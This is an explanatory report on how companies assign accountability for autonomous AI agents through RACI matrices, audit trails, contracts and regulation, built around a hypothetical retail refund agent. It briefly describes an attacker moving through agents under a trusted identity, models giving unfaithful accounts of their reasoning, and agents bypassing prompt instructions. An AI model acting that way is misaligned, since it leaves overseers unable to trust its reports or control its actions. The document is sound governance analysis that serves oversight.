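# Responsibility matrices, audit trails and data localisation rules for autonomous AI agents

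## What an auditor needs to know about an agent

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions over several steps with limited human direction. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and move money, and they have three main tools for keeping that work accountable. A responsibility matrix is a table showing who carries out each task or decision, who answers for it, who advises on it and who is told about it. An audit trail is a record of actions that lets someone else reconstruct and check them later. Data localisation rules are laws that require companies to store or process certain data in a particular country. All three are older than AI agents, and it is unclear whether they still work for software that takes hundreds of thousands of actions a day.

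Singapore's guidance for companies, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), acknowledges that there is no settled definition of an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, probably gives the most useful account for an auditor. It describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. It does not count a system without this loop as an agent. The model itself only produces output, usually text. The surrounding software, which the paper calls the harness, turns some of that output into tool calls, which are requests to other programs, such as a database query, an email or a payment. Tool calls are the natural unit for an auditor to count because they are where the model's output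 leads to action.

The loop also splits decisions between the user and the agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) separates goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which passes to the agent. For example, a manager sets the goal "settle refund requests under our policy", and the model picks the steps. Those steps can include delegating tasks to other agents, which the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among the ordinary things an agent does.

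### One refund, step by step

A hypothetical retailer has customers in Germany and India. Its refund agent handles 20,000 cases a day, with 15 recorded actions per case, for a total of 300,000 actions a day, or about 110 million a year. A US company hosts the trained model and runs it on each input to produce an output, a step called inference. The retailer also operates a second agent that checks cases for fraud. Three more companies supply payment, translation and log storage.

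A customer in Germany writes, in German, that a kettle arrived cracked, and asks for the money back. The invented run then goes like this:

| | Recorded action | Data goes to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The retailer's system opens a case with the customer's message | Retailer |
| 2 | Refund agent requests an English translation | Translation service |
| 3 | Refund agent produces a plan | Model host |
| 4 | Refund agent looks up the customer | Retailer |
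| 5 | Refund agent looks up the order | Retailer |
| 6 | Refund agent fetches the refund policy for the kettle | Retailer |
| 7 | Refund agent runs the eligibility check | Retailer |
| 8 | Refund agent hands the case to the fraud agent | Fraud agent |
| 9 | Fraud agent fetches the customer's past refunds | Retailer |
| 10 | Fraud agent compares the payment details with earlier cases | Retailer |
| 11 | Fraud agent returns its result: no sign of fraud | Refund agent |
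| 12 | Refund agent orders the refund | Payment service |
| 13 | Refund agent marks the order as refunded | Retailer |
| 14 | Refund agent requests a German translation of its reply | Translation service |
| 15 | Refund agent sends the reply and closes the case | Customer |

Two companies receive far more data than the table shows. The harness sends each result back to the US model host as input for the next step, so the host receives the customer's name, order and refund history during one case. The log-storage company receives all 15 entries.

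The hand-off in row 8 is simple. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that companies make their customer-facing agents follow a tightly defined procedure. Where such a system has several agents, one typically passes the whole case to the next, and often only one is active at a time. Even so, the hand-off lengthens the delegation chain, which is the sequence from the person who authorised a task, through each agent and tool, to the action taken. For the payment in row 12, the chain starts with whichever manager put the refund agent in charge of refunds, then runs through that agent to the payment service. It also includes a fraud result that the refund agent did not produce.

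The core of this run (rows 4 to 7, then 12 and 15) follows the procedure of a simulated support desk that Mohammadi (2026) built in *trajectory-judge* to test AI models as judges of agents' work. The desk's refund tool pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, just as a real payment system would. When an agent skips that check on a full-price order, the customer still gets the right amount and the same polite reply, so the mistake is not visible from outside.

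Mohammadi planted 300 faults in correct runs, and 200 of them left the reply unchanged. A mid-sized model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching faultless runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish the two. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 and flagged none of 100 clean runs. These were scripted faults in a toy setting, and the step-by-step judge missed most of the invented promises that Mohammadi added to replies, so the result doesn't show how well such judges would do in a real shop. The failure of the model that saw only the request and reply hardly depends on the setting, though, because no one can use the reply to tell apart two runs that end in the same one.

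Sometimes even a list of the agent's steps doesn't give an auditor enough information. *LedgerAgent* (2026) traces a retail task from a standard benchmark in which a customer returns a tablet and wants $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The agent agrees, but the customer paid by gift card, and store policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile. A separate policy check blocks the refund. Without that check, a log entry reading "refund, $989.70, successful" would show the right item and amount, and an auditor would need the original payment method and the policy to see the breach.

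### Accountability, auditability, auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people use loosely. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether the system complied with policy, assign responsibility for a violation, and so make somebody answer for it. Auditability is a property of a system that produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the activity of reconstructing what happened from the evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

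Nian and colleagues use the running example of an office agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have. The company must find out what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that most deployed agent systems cannot support confident answers to these questions. They name five conditions a system must meet before an audit can reach a defensible verdict, including recoverable actions and a record protected against tampering.

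The retailer can start an audit at any time, but the agent must already have been auditable during the period under audit. If the January log omits the eligibility check, no later analysis can recover it.

Nian and colleagues go further and claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is close to true by definition in their sense of "accountable", but too strong in the everyday sense, since a court might order the retailer to repay a customer without seeing any log entries. Without evidence, however, the retailer can't tell whether its own instructions, the fraud agent or a supplier caused the error, so it can't fix the error or recover the cost from someone else. The empirical support is also weaker than the argument. Nian and colleagues used their own tools to test separate pieces (a scan of open-source code, a checkpoint for tool calls, and a method for working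 out which agent wrote what), and they acknowledge that they have not shown a complete audit of one deployed system.

### What each tool is for

An auditor uses the responsibility matrix to find out who answers for a refund. Its key entry is the accountable owner, the one named person, such as a refunds manager, who answers for the outcome of a row. The audit trail records what happened. Localisation rules, together with a map of the deployment's data flows, help establish where the data went and whose law applies to it. The auditor needs all three. If an eligibility check is skipped, the auditor needs the log to discover the omission and the matrix to find out whose job it was to notice. Even if both are in order, the log may be stored in a country where the auditor has no right to open it.

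The vocabulary of the third tool is the easiest to muddle:

- Data residency is the place where an organisation stores or processes data, whether it chose that place, promised it in a contract or had no legal alternative.
- A data localisation rule is a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside a country; ITIF (2021), a US think tank, describes it as forced local data residency.
- A data transfer is the sending of data to another country, or the giving of access to someone there.

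Governments can restrict cross-border data transfers without requiring local storage, and the OECD treats the two as distinct kinds of measure. It adds that a complete ban on transfers has the same effect in practice as a local storage requirement, because the data then has to stay in the country.

Transfers are also hard to spot. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts them without defining them, so the board of European data protection authorities, EDPB (2023), set three tests that a transfer must meet. As the law firm Paul Hastings lists them from the 2021 draft, the exporting organisation must be subject to the GDPR for that processing, it must disclose the data or make it available to another organisation, and the recipient must be outside the EU or be an international body. "Make available" is broad. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, creating an account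 or granting access rights may be enough, even if nobody ever logs in. Suppose the invented retailer keeps its German customers' log entries on a server in Frankfurt and gives a support firm in India a password. The retailer has probably made a transfer, even though no file has moved.

### Where older controls strain

Much of what companies know about supervising people also applies to agents. Reid and colleagues list narrow permissions, separation of duties so that no one both initiates and approves a consequential action, audit trails, and checks on suppliers. The invented retailer already separates duties by leaving the fraud check to a different agent. Problems arise where a control assumes something about the work that is no longer true.

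One such assumption is that the path a case can take is known in advance. An auditor of a conventional refund program can read the code and see every possible route. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from four other countries, says that identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions, and that agents may start sub-agents or extended delegation chains that operators do not always see. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for seeing the route because, as Reed and colleagues point out, a model will produce a plausible account of its reasoning that may not match how it reached the decision.

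Companies can remove some of this freedom. If the payment tool rejects any request that lacks an eligibility result, the agent at Mohammadi's desk can no longer skip the eligibility check, and the auditor has one less thing to look for. Reid and colleagues note that this makes the agent less able to handle unusual cases. That seems a good trade for refunds, though the model still chooses what to look up and what to tell the customer.

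Five companies, counting the retailer, take part in the invented refund, and none of them sees all of it. Reed and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how others will use it, and the business that uses it may never hear of those weaknesses. Some risks arise only when the parts run together, so they belong to no single supplier. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications of language models, starts from the same observation and treats the whole arrangement, rather than the model, as the thing to govern.

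The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case similar to the refund agent. A company lets an agent sort support tickets and adds a scheduling component from another supplier without reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component, exploits permissions that the agent checked only once, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. In a companion case, the attacker works through a trusted agent's identity, so the log entries look legitimate, which should worry an auditor more than a missing log would. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and an agent with access to payments and customer records arguably exceeds that limit.

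Nobody can watch everything the agents do, either. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), oversight of earlier AI systems meant checking a single output, such as a risk score. The invented retailer's agents produce three or four recorded actions every second, day and night. At ten seconds per action, a full human review would take about 833 hours of work a day, or just over a hundred people on eight-hour shifts. Each case would take two and a half minutes to review, which is perhaps not far from the time a clerk would need to settle the refund by hand. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the cost of effective oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent, and that emergency switches and rollbacks may not help once an action is irreversible.

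Speed also changes how errors spread. A clerk who misreads the refund policy gets only their own cases wrong, but one mistaken line in the refund agent's instructions applies to all 20,000 cases the same day, because every running copy works from the same text. The retailer also cannot discipline the agent. Reid and colleagues observe that dismissal and liability deter people but not software whose identity may last only as long as a task. They conclude that each agent needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions, for the business process it carries out and for the limits placed on it.

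## Drawing up the responsibility matrix

Most organisations that draw up a responsibility matrix use a form called the RACI chart. Tasks or decisions run down the side, people or posts run across the top, and a letter in each cell shows that person's part. UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, a short guide from the University of California, San Francisco, defines the letters:

- R (responsible) is the person who does the work. Every row needs one, and UCSF discourages having more. People who help with part of the task get a lower-case r.
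- A (accountable) is the person who ultimately answers for the work or decision. A row can have only one.
- C (consulted) is anyone who must give input beforehand.
- I (informed) is anyone who must hear about it afterwards.

The limit on A's matters most because two managers who both answer for refunds can each assume that the other is watching. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (2026), a guide to managing such devices, warns that no one is accountable when everyone is responsible.

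The responsibility matrix comes from project management, where ordinary lines of authority work badly. *Delegation and a sharing of authority by the project manager* explains that authority normally runs from superior to subordinate, but a project adds horizontal and diagonal relationships. In the 1950s the engineering company Bechtel dealt with this by giving one person most of the responsibility. According to *Project management through the 1950s* (2011), Bechtel first used the title "project manager" for someone working largely alone in a remote and often hostile place. The matrix dates from at least 1954, when Alfred Larke described a "linear responsibility chart" in a business magazine.

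*Responsibility Charting in Corrections*, the late-1970s article by Gilmore and Nelson that gives this history, also describes a group of managers filling in a chart. In October 1976 the Michigan Department of Corrections split its probation and parole service into three regions, and staff disagreed about who now decided what. About twenty managers each filled in a chart alone to show how they understood the new arrangement. Ten thought the central office had to approve leases, although the reorganisation aimed to take such decisions away from it. After discussion, the managers agreed that area managers would prepare leases, regional administrators would approve them, and the central office would not be told.

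The participants were enthusiastic, but Gilmore and Nelson don't report whether the parole service improved. Later evidence is not much stronger. *Creating effective academic research teams* (2020) cites research linking clear roles to better team performance. It also reports an early positive impact from its own two tools, one of which is a charter setting out a team's goals and roles. Neither work compares similar organisations with and without a matrix, and neither concerns AI agents. There is little evidence, then, that a matrix improves outcomes, but it does bring disagreements into the open before anything goes wrong, as it did in Michigan, and it gives an auditor a named person to start with.

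### Rows by stage or by decision

Many matrices have a row for each stage of a project, such as design, testing and launch. IMDA's framework for Singapore divides the work in roughly this way, among four groups:

| Group | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Leaders | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and rules for escalating problems |
| Product teams | Design, build, test and monitor the agent; teach people to use it |
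| Security teams | Set minimum protections; attack the system to find weaknesses |
| Users, such as employees who rely on the agent's output | Follow the usage policy, attend training, report faults |

IMDA offers this as an illustration, and it is a sensible way to divide a development project. But if the invented retailer's agent paid a refund without checking eligibility, an auditor using the table would find the team that tested the agent and the leaders who permitted its use, neither of whom is obviously accountable for the payment.

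In the framework's case study from the accounting firm PwC, PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for the responsible use of the application and for adequate human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, and an in-house development team builds the application, monitors it and handles changes of model. The specialists who asked for the draft must check and approve it before anyone relies on it. The arrangement relies heavily on this last check, which is also the hardest part to copy. The invented refund agent, for example, settles 20,000 cases a day, and nobody reads most of them before the money goes out.

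*A decision-rights register for AI agents in private capital firms* (Coney, October 2026) proposes a record organised around decisions. The record would show which AI systems can make decisions, who reviews and approves their output, and how the firm documents each decision. Coney complains that AI policies repeatedly call for human oversight without naming who should provide it, when in the work that person steps in, or what they should check. An investor or regulator who asks how a firm reached a decision wants to know whether a named person owned it and whether there is a record.

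For an agent in operation, rows by decision are better than rows by project stage. The agent keeps making the same few kinds of decision thousands of times a day after the project stages have ended, and complaints are about those decisions. Rows by stage are still useful for development work, and the retailer could keep them in a separate chart.

### Why an agent can be responsible but not accountable

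The Australian Government separates responsibility from accountability in an addendum to its technical standard for AI in government. Criterion AGT.1.1 requires agencies to identify the responsibilities of AI agents and the human accountability for resulting decisions, even where the agents act on their own across several steps. The criterion also covers data that comes from or goes to outside systems. Criterion AGT.1.2 requires human oversight, and its suggestions include a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

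Whoever holds the A has to explain the decision, change how the next one is made and bear some consequence if it was wrong. An agent can't reliably explain itself, and no penalty deters it. With an agent in the A column, the retailer would have nobody to question. Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reports that the UK's data regulator likewise holds companies responsible for protecting personal data even when the AI acts autonomously. The matrix cannot settle who is legally liable.

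Even the R role describes the refund agent only loosely. UCSF defines the R as the person who does the work, and Gilmore and Nelson expect that person to answer for failures to act as well as for mistakes. The refund agent can't answer for a refund it never started, so its accountable owner has to look for cases it failed to act on as well as for wrong payments.

### Building the matrix

The matrix starts with a list of decisions. In Michigan, five managers each wrote down the 30 decisions they faced most often, then merged their lists into one of 35. They removed verbs that hinted at who should decide. Gilmore and Nelson also warn against vague rows such as "hiring", which is too broad to argue about, and prefer "hiring above grade 12 for positions within a region". For the invented retailer, "refunds above €200" is similarly better than "refunds".

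The log of one refund is a good but incomplete source for this list. Most of the 15 recorded actions are lookups, and only a few involve a decision that someone might later dispute, such as whether the customer is eligible, whether the case looks fraudulent and whether to pay. Decisions that affect every case, such as changing the agent's instructions or giving it a new tool, don't appear in the log of any single refund.

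The next step is to rank the tasks. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, scored each type of IT support ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent alone handles password resets and other tickets where a mistake would be minor and fully reversible. These make up 60% of tickets, and a sample is audited every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

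Refunds do not fit this scheme neatly. IMDA lists payments among irreversible actions, so even a €40 refund would fail Dayos's test for full automation. The retailer may reasonably decide that it can absorb a wrong €40 payment and set the limit at €200. It should also count how many cases a decision affects. A mistaken instruction that overpays every customer by €5 costs €100,000 a day, far more than a single mistaken refund of €500. IMDA's framework includes "prompt refinements", meaning small changes to the agent's written instructions, among the minor changes that may get a lighter review. That seems too lenient for this agent, given how much one wrong sentence could cost.

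Each row then needs an owner. *Collaborative leadership in team science* (2023) advises choosing someone with a stake in the matter and the authority to enlist others. It observes that teams without such a person turn to senior people who are often overstretched and not close to the problem. For an agent, the owner's authority has to include the power to stop it without first persuading the engineering department, because an owner who lacks that power is only being consulted.

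Before settling on names, the retailer should have everyone fill in the chart alone and anonymously, as in the Michigan ballot. Gilmore and Nelson found that anonymity kept superiors and colleagues from dominating the result. Any remaining disagreement is worth recording. *Translating algorithmic fairness into health practice* (2026) mapped 22 tasks in a health project, with exactly one accountable role for each, and told contributors to note any uncertainty instead of forcing an assignment. That matrix named roles rather than individuals, which is enough for research. But an auditor investigating a January refund needs to know who held the role then, so the retailer should record both roles and names and keep dated copies of old versions.

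The next step is to decide which actions need human approval. IMDA suggests requiring it for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and letting users set further limits. The approval request should be short but make the risk clear, and for high-risk actions the approver can be asked for written reasons. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA prefers controls in the surrounding system to instructions in the prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget". The retailer's payment service should therefore reject any refund above €200 that lacks a clerk's approval, regardless of the agent's instructions.

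Agents run on nights and weekends, so each owner needs a deputy with the same powers. Someone on a 40-hour week is away for more than three-quarters of the hours in which the refund agent runs. The fraud manager would be a poor deputy for the refunds manager, because one person would temporarily control both the payments and the check on them. When neither owner nor deputy can be reached, IMDA recommends that the system refuse the action by default. For the retailer, a large refund then waits until morning, which annoys the customer but is easy to put right.

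The last step is to list the events that should trigger a review of the matrix. IMDA includes technical changes (a new model or tool), changes in the business, worsening performance and new regulation. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR* (2025), a protocol for therapy that combines AI and virtual reality, attaches a checklist to every major version or model update. The checklist covers a plan for undoing the change and a named owner. The retailer should add the departure of anyone in the A column and set a fixed review date. Gilmore and Nelson treat the finished chart as a contract for a set period, during which people collect examples of its failures.

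### A matrix for the refund agent

Here is the result for the invented retailer. The letters run across the top so that each cell can hold a name or post.

| Decision | R | A | C | I | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of €200 or less | Refund agent | Refunds manager | Fraud agent | Customer | None; clerks check a sample |
| Refund above €200 | Refund clerk (r: refund agent) | Refunds manager | Fraud agent | Customer | Clerk approves each one |
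| Refusal on suspicion of fraud | Fraud analyst (r: fraud agent) | Fraud manager | Refund clerk | Customer | Analyst approves each one |
| Change to the €200 limit | Refunds manager | Finance director | Fraud manager | Engineering lead | Finance director |
| Change to the refund agent's instructions | Engineering lead | Refunds manager | Fraud manager | Refund clerks | Refunds manager, after a test |
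| New tool or supplier | Engineering lead | Security lead | Refunds manager, privacy lead | Finance director | Security lead |
| Stopping the refund agent | Clerk on duty | Refunds manager | Nobody | Engineering lead, fraud manager | None |
| Restarting it | Engineering lead | Refunds manager | Security lead | Refund clerks | Refunds manager |

The refund for the cracked kettle falls under the top row. The agent pays it, and the refunds manager is accountable for the payment even though nobody reviewed it. If the agent skipped the eligibility check, the manager should have been sampling enough payments to notice.

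Large refunds need clerks to approve them. If 2% of cases, or 400 a day, exceed €200 and each approval takes two and a half minutes, the work takes nearly 17 hours a day, or just over two clerks on eight-hour shifts. The clerks also need the right facts on screen, including the original payment method, the detail missing in the gift-card case from *LedgerAgent*.

The refunds manager doesn't set the €200 limit alone, because raising it would cut the manager's staffing bill. Stopping the agent requires no approval or consultation, because a needless stop delays some refunds, while a late one may cost the retailer money it can't get back. Restarting has a separate row because the pressure to reopen the queue will be strong, and someone has to confirm that the fault is gone.

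Gilmore and Nelson recommend checking each row of a finished chart for a missing R, which suggests that everyone is waiting for someone else, and for several approvers, who can shift blame among themselves. They also check each person's column for too much work. The refunds manager here holds five of the eight A's. That is defensible while there is one refund agent, because the person who answers for the payments also controls the instructions and the stop button. But the manager would have little capacity to take on a second agent.

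### Where matrices fail

A matrix can pass these checks and still not match how the organisation works. *Strengthening global health security* (2022) reviews a Public Health England project that supported health systems abroad. Country leads drew up annual work plans with their local partners, but had no budget of their own and no authority to move money when circumstances changed. The London team had to agree to every change, which sometimes slowed the response. A later RACI analysis also found that the project lead, technical leads and country leads had initially shared responsibility or accountability for several functions.

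A drill shows whether the person accountable for an agent has the authority to stop it. At an unannounced time, someone asks the refunds manager to stop the agent without calling anyone, and times the response. If the manager needs a password from engineering, either the A (accountable) is in the wrong column or the manager is missing a permission.

Overload is easy to miss because agents take little effort to add. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. One of its case studies, Stability Solutions, runs 26 agents around the clock across almost all company functions. If a single manager owned that many, a 40-hour week would leave about an hour and a half for each agent. A company can spot overload by counting each person's A's across all its matrices, or by checking when each owner last looked at each agent's records. It should count R's too. The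 sample matrix in *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR* has one A in each of its six rows, as it should, but the project manager has an R in all six.

Some decisions aren't clearly covered by any one row. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Both may be following their instructions, but someone still has to own the conflict. At the invented retailer, a fraud warning sends the case to the fraud manager's row, which settles most such conflicts. But suppose a customer makes five claims of €190 in a month. Each is below the limit and shows no sign of fraud on its own, but together they come to €950 that no clerk has seen. A monthly limit per customer would close this gap. To find other gaps, the retailer can give several managers the same 20 recent cases and ask each separately who owned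 the decision. Where their answers differ, the matrix needs another row or a clearer one.

Unclear assignments also produce unfair blame. Gilmore and Nelson describe a superior who thinks a subordinate is in charge of something, while the subordinate expects only to be consulted. The superior sees no initiative and turns to other people, and the subordinate takes this as proof that they are not in charge. The subordinate is then held responsible for an assignment that was never clear.

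A refund clerk could be treated unfairly in a similar way. The clerk sees what the approval screen shows, has a couple of minutes per case and can't change the agent's instructions. If the clerk held the A for large refunds, the retailer could blame the clerk for a fault in those instructions. The refunds manager holds it because the manager controls the instructions, the screen and the number of clerks. If reviewers keep attributing wrong refunds to the person who clicked "approve", the retailer should check whether the matrix assigns accountability to the wrong person before it blames the clerk.

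### Approval by reflex

Experience with programmers who supervise coding agents suggests that the clerk's approval is also the weakest control in the matrix. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts.

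That figure proves little on its own, since most of the commands are probably safe. A test by Anthropic, summarised by the software vendor Hyrax, provides stronger evidence. People caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline over a session. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published these results while making automated review the default in its own product. Results for computer commands also may not apply to refunds, but the gap is very large.

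Each clerk at the invented retailer would see nearly 200 refunds a day, far beyond the point at which the programmers' attention had faded. If 1% of the 400 large refunds are wrong, there are four wrong refunds a day. Clerks who catch 5% of them will stop one every five days.

The same figures suggest a better use of people's time. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and approve individual requests with little scrutiny. Some of the difference may reflect taste, since a user can dislike a plan that is safe. But the retailer would probably gain more from an hour spent reviewing a change to the agent's instructions, which happens a few times a month, than from another hour of approving payments. Automated checks can cover the payments and clerks can handle the cases those checks flag, while the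 refunds manager remains accountable (A) as before.

IMDA recommends tracking two signs of declining human oversight. One is the override rate, the share of the agent's proposals that people reject or change, and a low rate may indicate rubber-stamping. The other is response time, where a short time may indicate fatigue or too much trust in the system. Both are easy to collect, but neither measures whether people catch mistakes. If four of an agent's 400 proposed refunds are wrong, a clerk who makes no mistakes overrides 1% and a clerk who approves everything overrides none. A clerk who rejects 3% at random has the highest override rate but catches almost none of the errors. Response times are also hard to interpret, because an experienced clerk may settle a simple case in 20 seconds and a distracted one may leave the window open for five minutes. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers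 whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', but that won't help if the whole team is equally tired.

Anthropic's test measured the share of bad actions that people stop, which the retailer also needs to know. The retailer can measure this in daily work by slipping refunds it knows to be wrong into the clerks' queue, say ten per clerk each month, and counting how many the clerks reject. The payment service has to block these test refunds even if a clerk approves them. The share rejected should go to the refunds manager, who decides how many cases each clerk has to review.

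## Making the assignments binding: contracts, regulators and courts

The matrix for the invented refund agent binds only people who work for the retailer. If the refunds manager neglects the job, the retailer can discipline or dismiss them. But the US company that hosts the model never agreed to the matrix, and a customer who sues over a refused refund has no reason to care who is marked A (accountable). A regulator may treat the matrix as evidence of how the retailer organised itself, then decide that the law puts the duty on someone else.

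Contracts bind the suppliers who sign them, and statutes give companies duties based on their role. Some financial regulators hold named managers personally accountable, and courts decide who pays for harm.

### Contracts with suppliers

Regulators increasingly expect companies to settle responsibilities in their contracts. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner* (2026) lists this among regulators' main concerns in March 2026, along with access controls and human oversight. One example it gives is guidelines from Japan's economy ministry for suppliers of software and IT services. Under these guidelines, suppliers should design their products securely, deal with vulnerabilities and share information about incidents. Customers should specify their security requirements and run the systems properly, and the contract should reflect this division of responsibilities.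 The guidelines cover cybersecurity, but the same approach suits contracts for AI agents.

The retailer can use its matrix to work out which contractual promises it needs. The refunds manager must approve any change to the agent's instructions after a test, but the model host could change the agent's behaviour just as much by replacing the model. The contract should require the host to give notice of a replacement and keep the old model running until the retailer has repeated its test. The clerk on duty can stop the agent, but payments already in the queue will still go out unless the payment service has promised to cancel them.

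Contracts also settle who bears a loss, and they often cap a party's liability. Suppose the host replaces the model without notice and the agent starts overpaying every customer by €5. At 20,000 cases a day, the retailer loses €300,000 if it takes three days to catch the error. If the contract caps the host's liability at €30,000, the retailer bears 90% of the loss. The contract does not reduce a customer's claim against the retailer, because the customer never signed it.

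Data protection law also limits what contracts can do. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists the difficulty of determining these roles along the supply chain as a new risk of AI agents. In the invented refund example, the retailer is the controller, and the host is a processor as long as it follows the retailer's instructions. If the host uses customers' messages to improve its own models, it becomes a controller for that use, even if the contract calls it a processor.

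### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. AAIF, a foundation that promotes open standards for agents, explains that the Act has no separate category for agents and distinguishes a general model from the finished system. A company therefore can't rely on its model supplier's compliance to cover the agent it builds. The hypothetical retailer built its refund agent on the host's model and runs the agent under its own name, so it is probably both provider and deployer.

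The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who can receive an essential service. For standalone systems, these rules start in December 2027. They divide the work as follows:

| Company | Main duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Provider | Manage risks; test and document the system; make human oversight possible; write instructions for use; monitor the system after release |
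| Importer or distributor | Check that the system carries the required marking and documents before passing it on |
| Deployer | Follow the instructions; appoint people to oversee the system; monitor it; suspend use and alert the provider if it poses a risk; keep logs |
| Supplier of a model, tool or component | Agree in writing with the provider on the information, access and help it will give |

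Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a responsibility matrix. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require a single accountable person, but an overseer who needs the engineering team's permission to stop the system arguably lacks the necessary authority.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A contract can reallocate the duties in the first case. The third case is the easiest to trigger by accident. AAIF gives the example of a company that connects a document summariser to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

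The same could happen with refunds. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, although customers must still be told they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. But suppose the retailer bought the agent from a software company, then told the agent to use customers' refund histories to decide who may pay in instalments. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so the retailer would become the provider of a system it didn't design. The software company would have to supply information and help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. One new line in the agent's instructions could cause all this, and the matrix currently lets the refunds manager approve such a change after consulting only the fraud manager. The retailer should therefore add a lawyer to the C (consulted) column of that row.

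### Senior managers in finance

The AI Act places its duties on organisations. In the UK, financial regulators can also pursue individuals under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Each senior manager at a bank, insurer or investment firm has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person answers for. Banks, insurers and the larger investment firms also keep a responsibilities map, a single document that shows how they have divided responsibilities and who reports to whom. The regulators can use both to find who was in charge of an area where something went wrong.

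Together, these documents work like a responsibility matrix with legal force, but each row covers a whole area of business. If a bank ran the refund agent, its chief operating officer might be responsible for "customer payments". The refunds manager's A would still be useful as an internal arrangement, but the regulator would pursue someone two or three levels higher.

To hold a senior manager responsible for a breach, the regulator must show that the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The consultants Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime never required managers to do everything themselves.

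Regulators have fined few people under the regime. The most useful case for agents is Carlos Abarca's. He was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, when it moved its customers to a new IT platform in April 2018 and many lost access to their accounts. A sister company had built the platform. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Abarca £81,620 in 2023 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised this supplier adequately. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready, with too little evidence to support them. A manager who accepts a model host's assurances in the same way could face a similar case.

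What counts as reasonable steps is less clear when software makes the decisions. In July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, published a review of AI by Sheldon Mills. The review concluded that the overall regulatory framework "remains sound", according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026). Aveni, which sells AI to financial firms, adds that the senior managers regime works well while people operate the AI, collaborate with it or act as its consultants. The regime comes under strain, it says, when people only approve or observe, because meaningful human control then becomes hard to prove.

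By that measure, the invented refund agent would be a difficult case. Clerks approve refunds above €200 but only observe the rest, apart from a sample that they check. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that the review recommends the FCA clarify how the regime applies when decisions are spread across several systems. Firms want this clarity too, though Aveni notes that none asked for a different model of accountability.

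The FCA has since published two sets of guidance. The first, from 19 October 2026, gives examples of good and poor practice, with governance and accountability among its three main subjects. In a briefing included in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with these examples and expects closer supervision.

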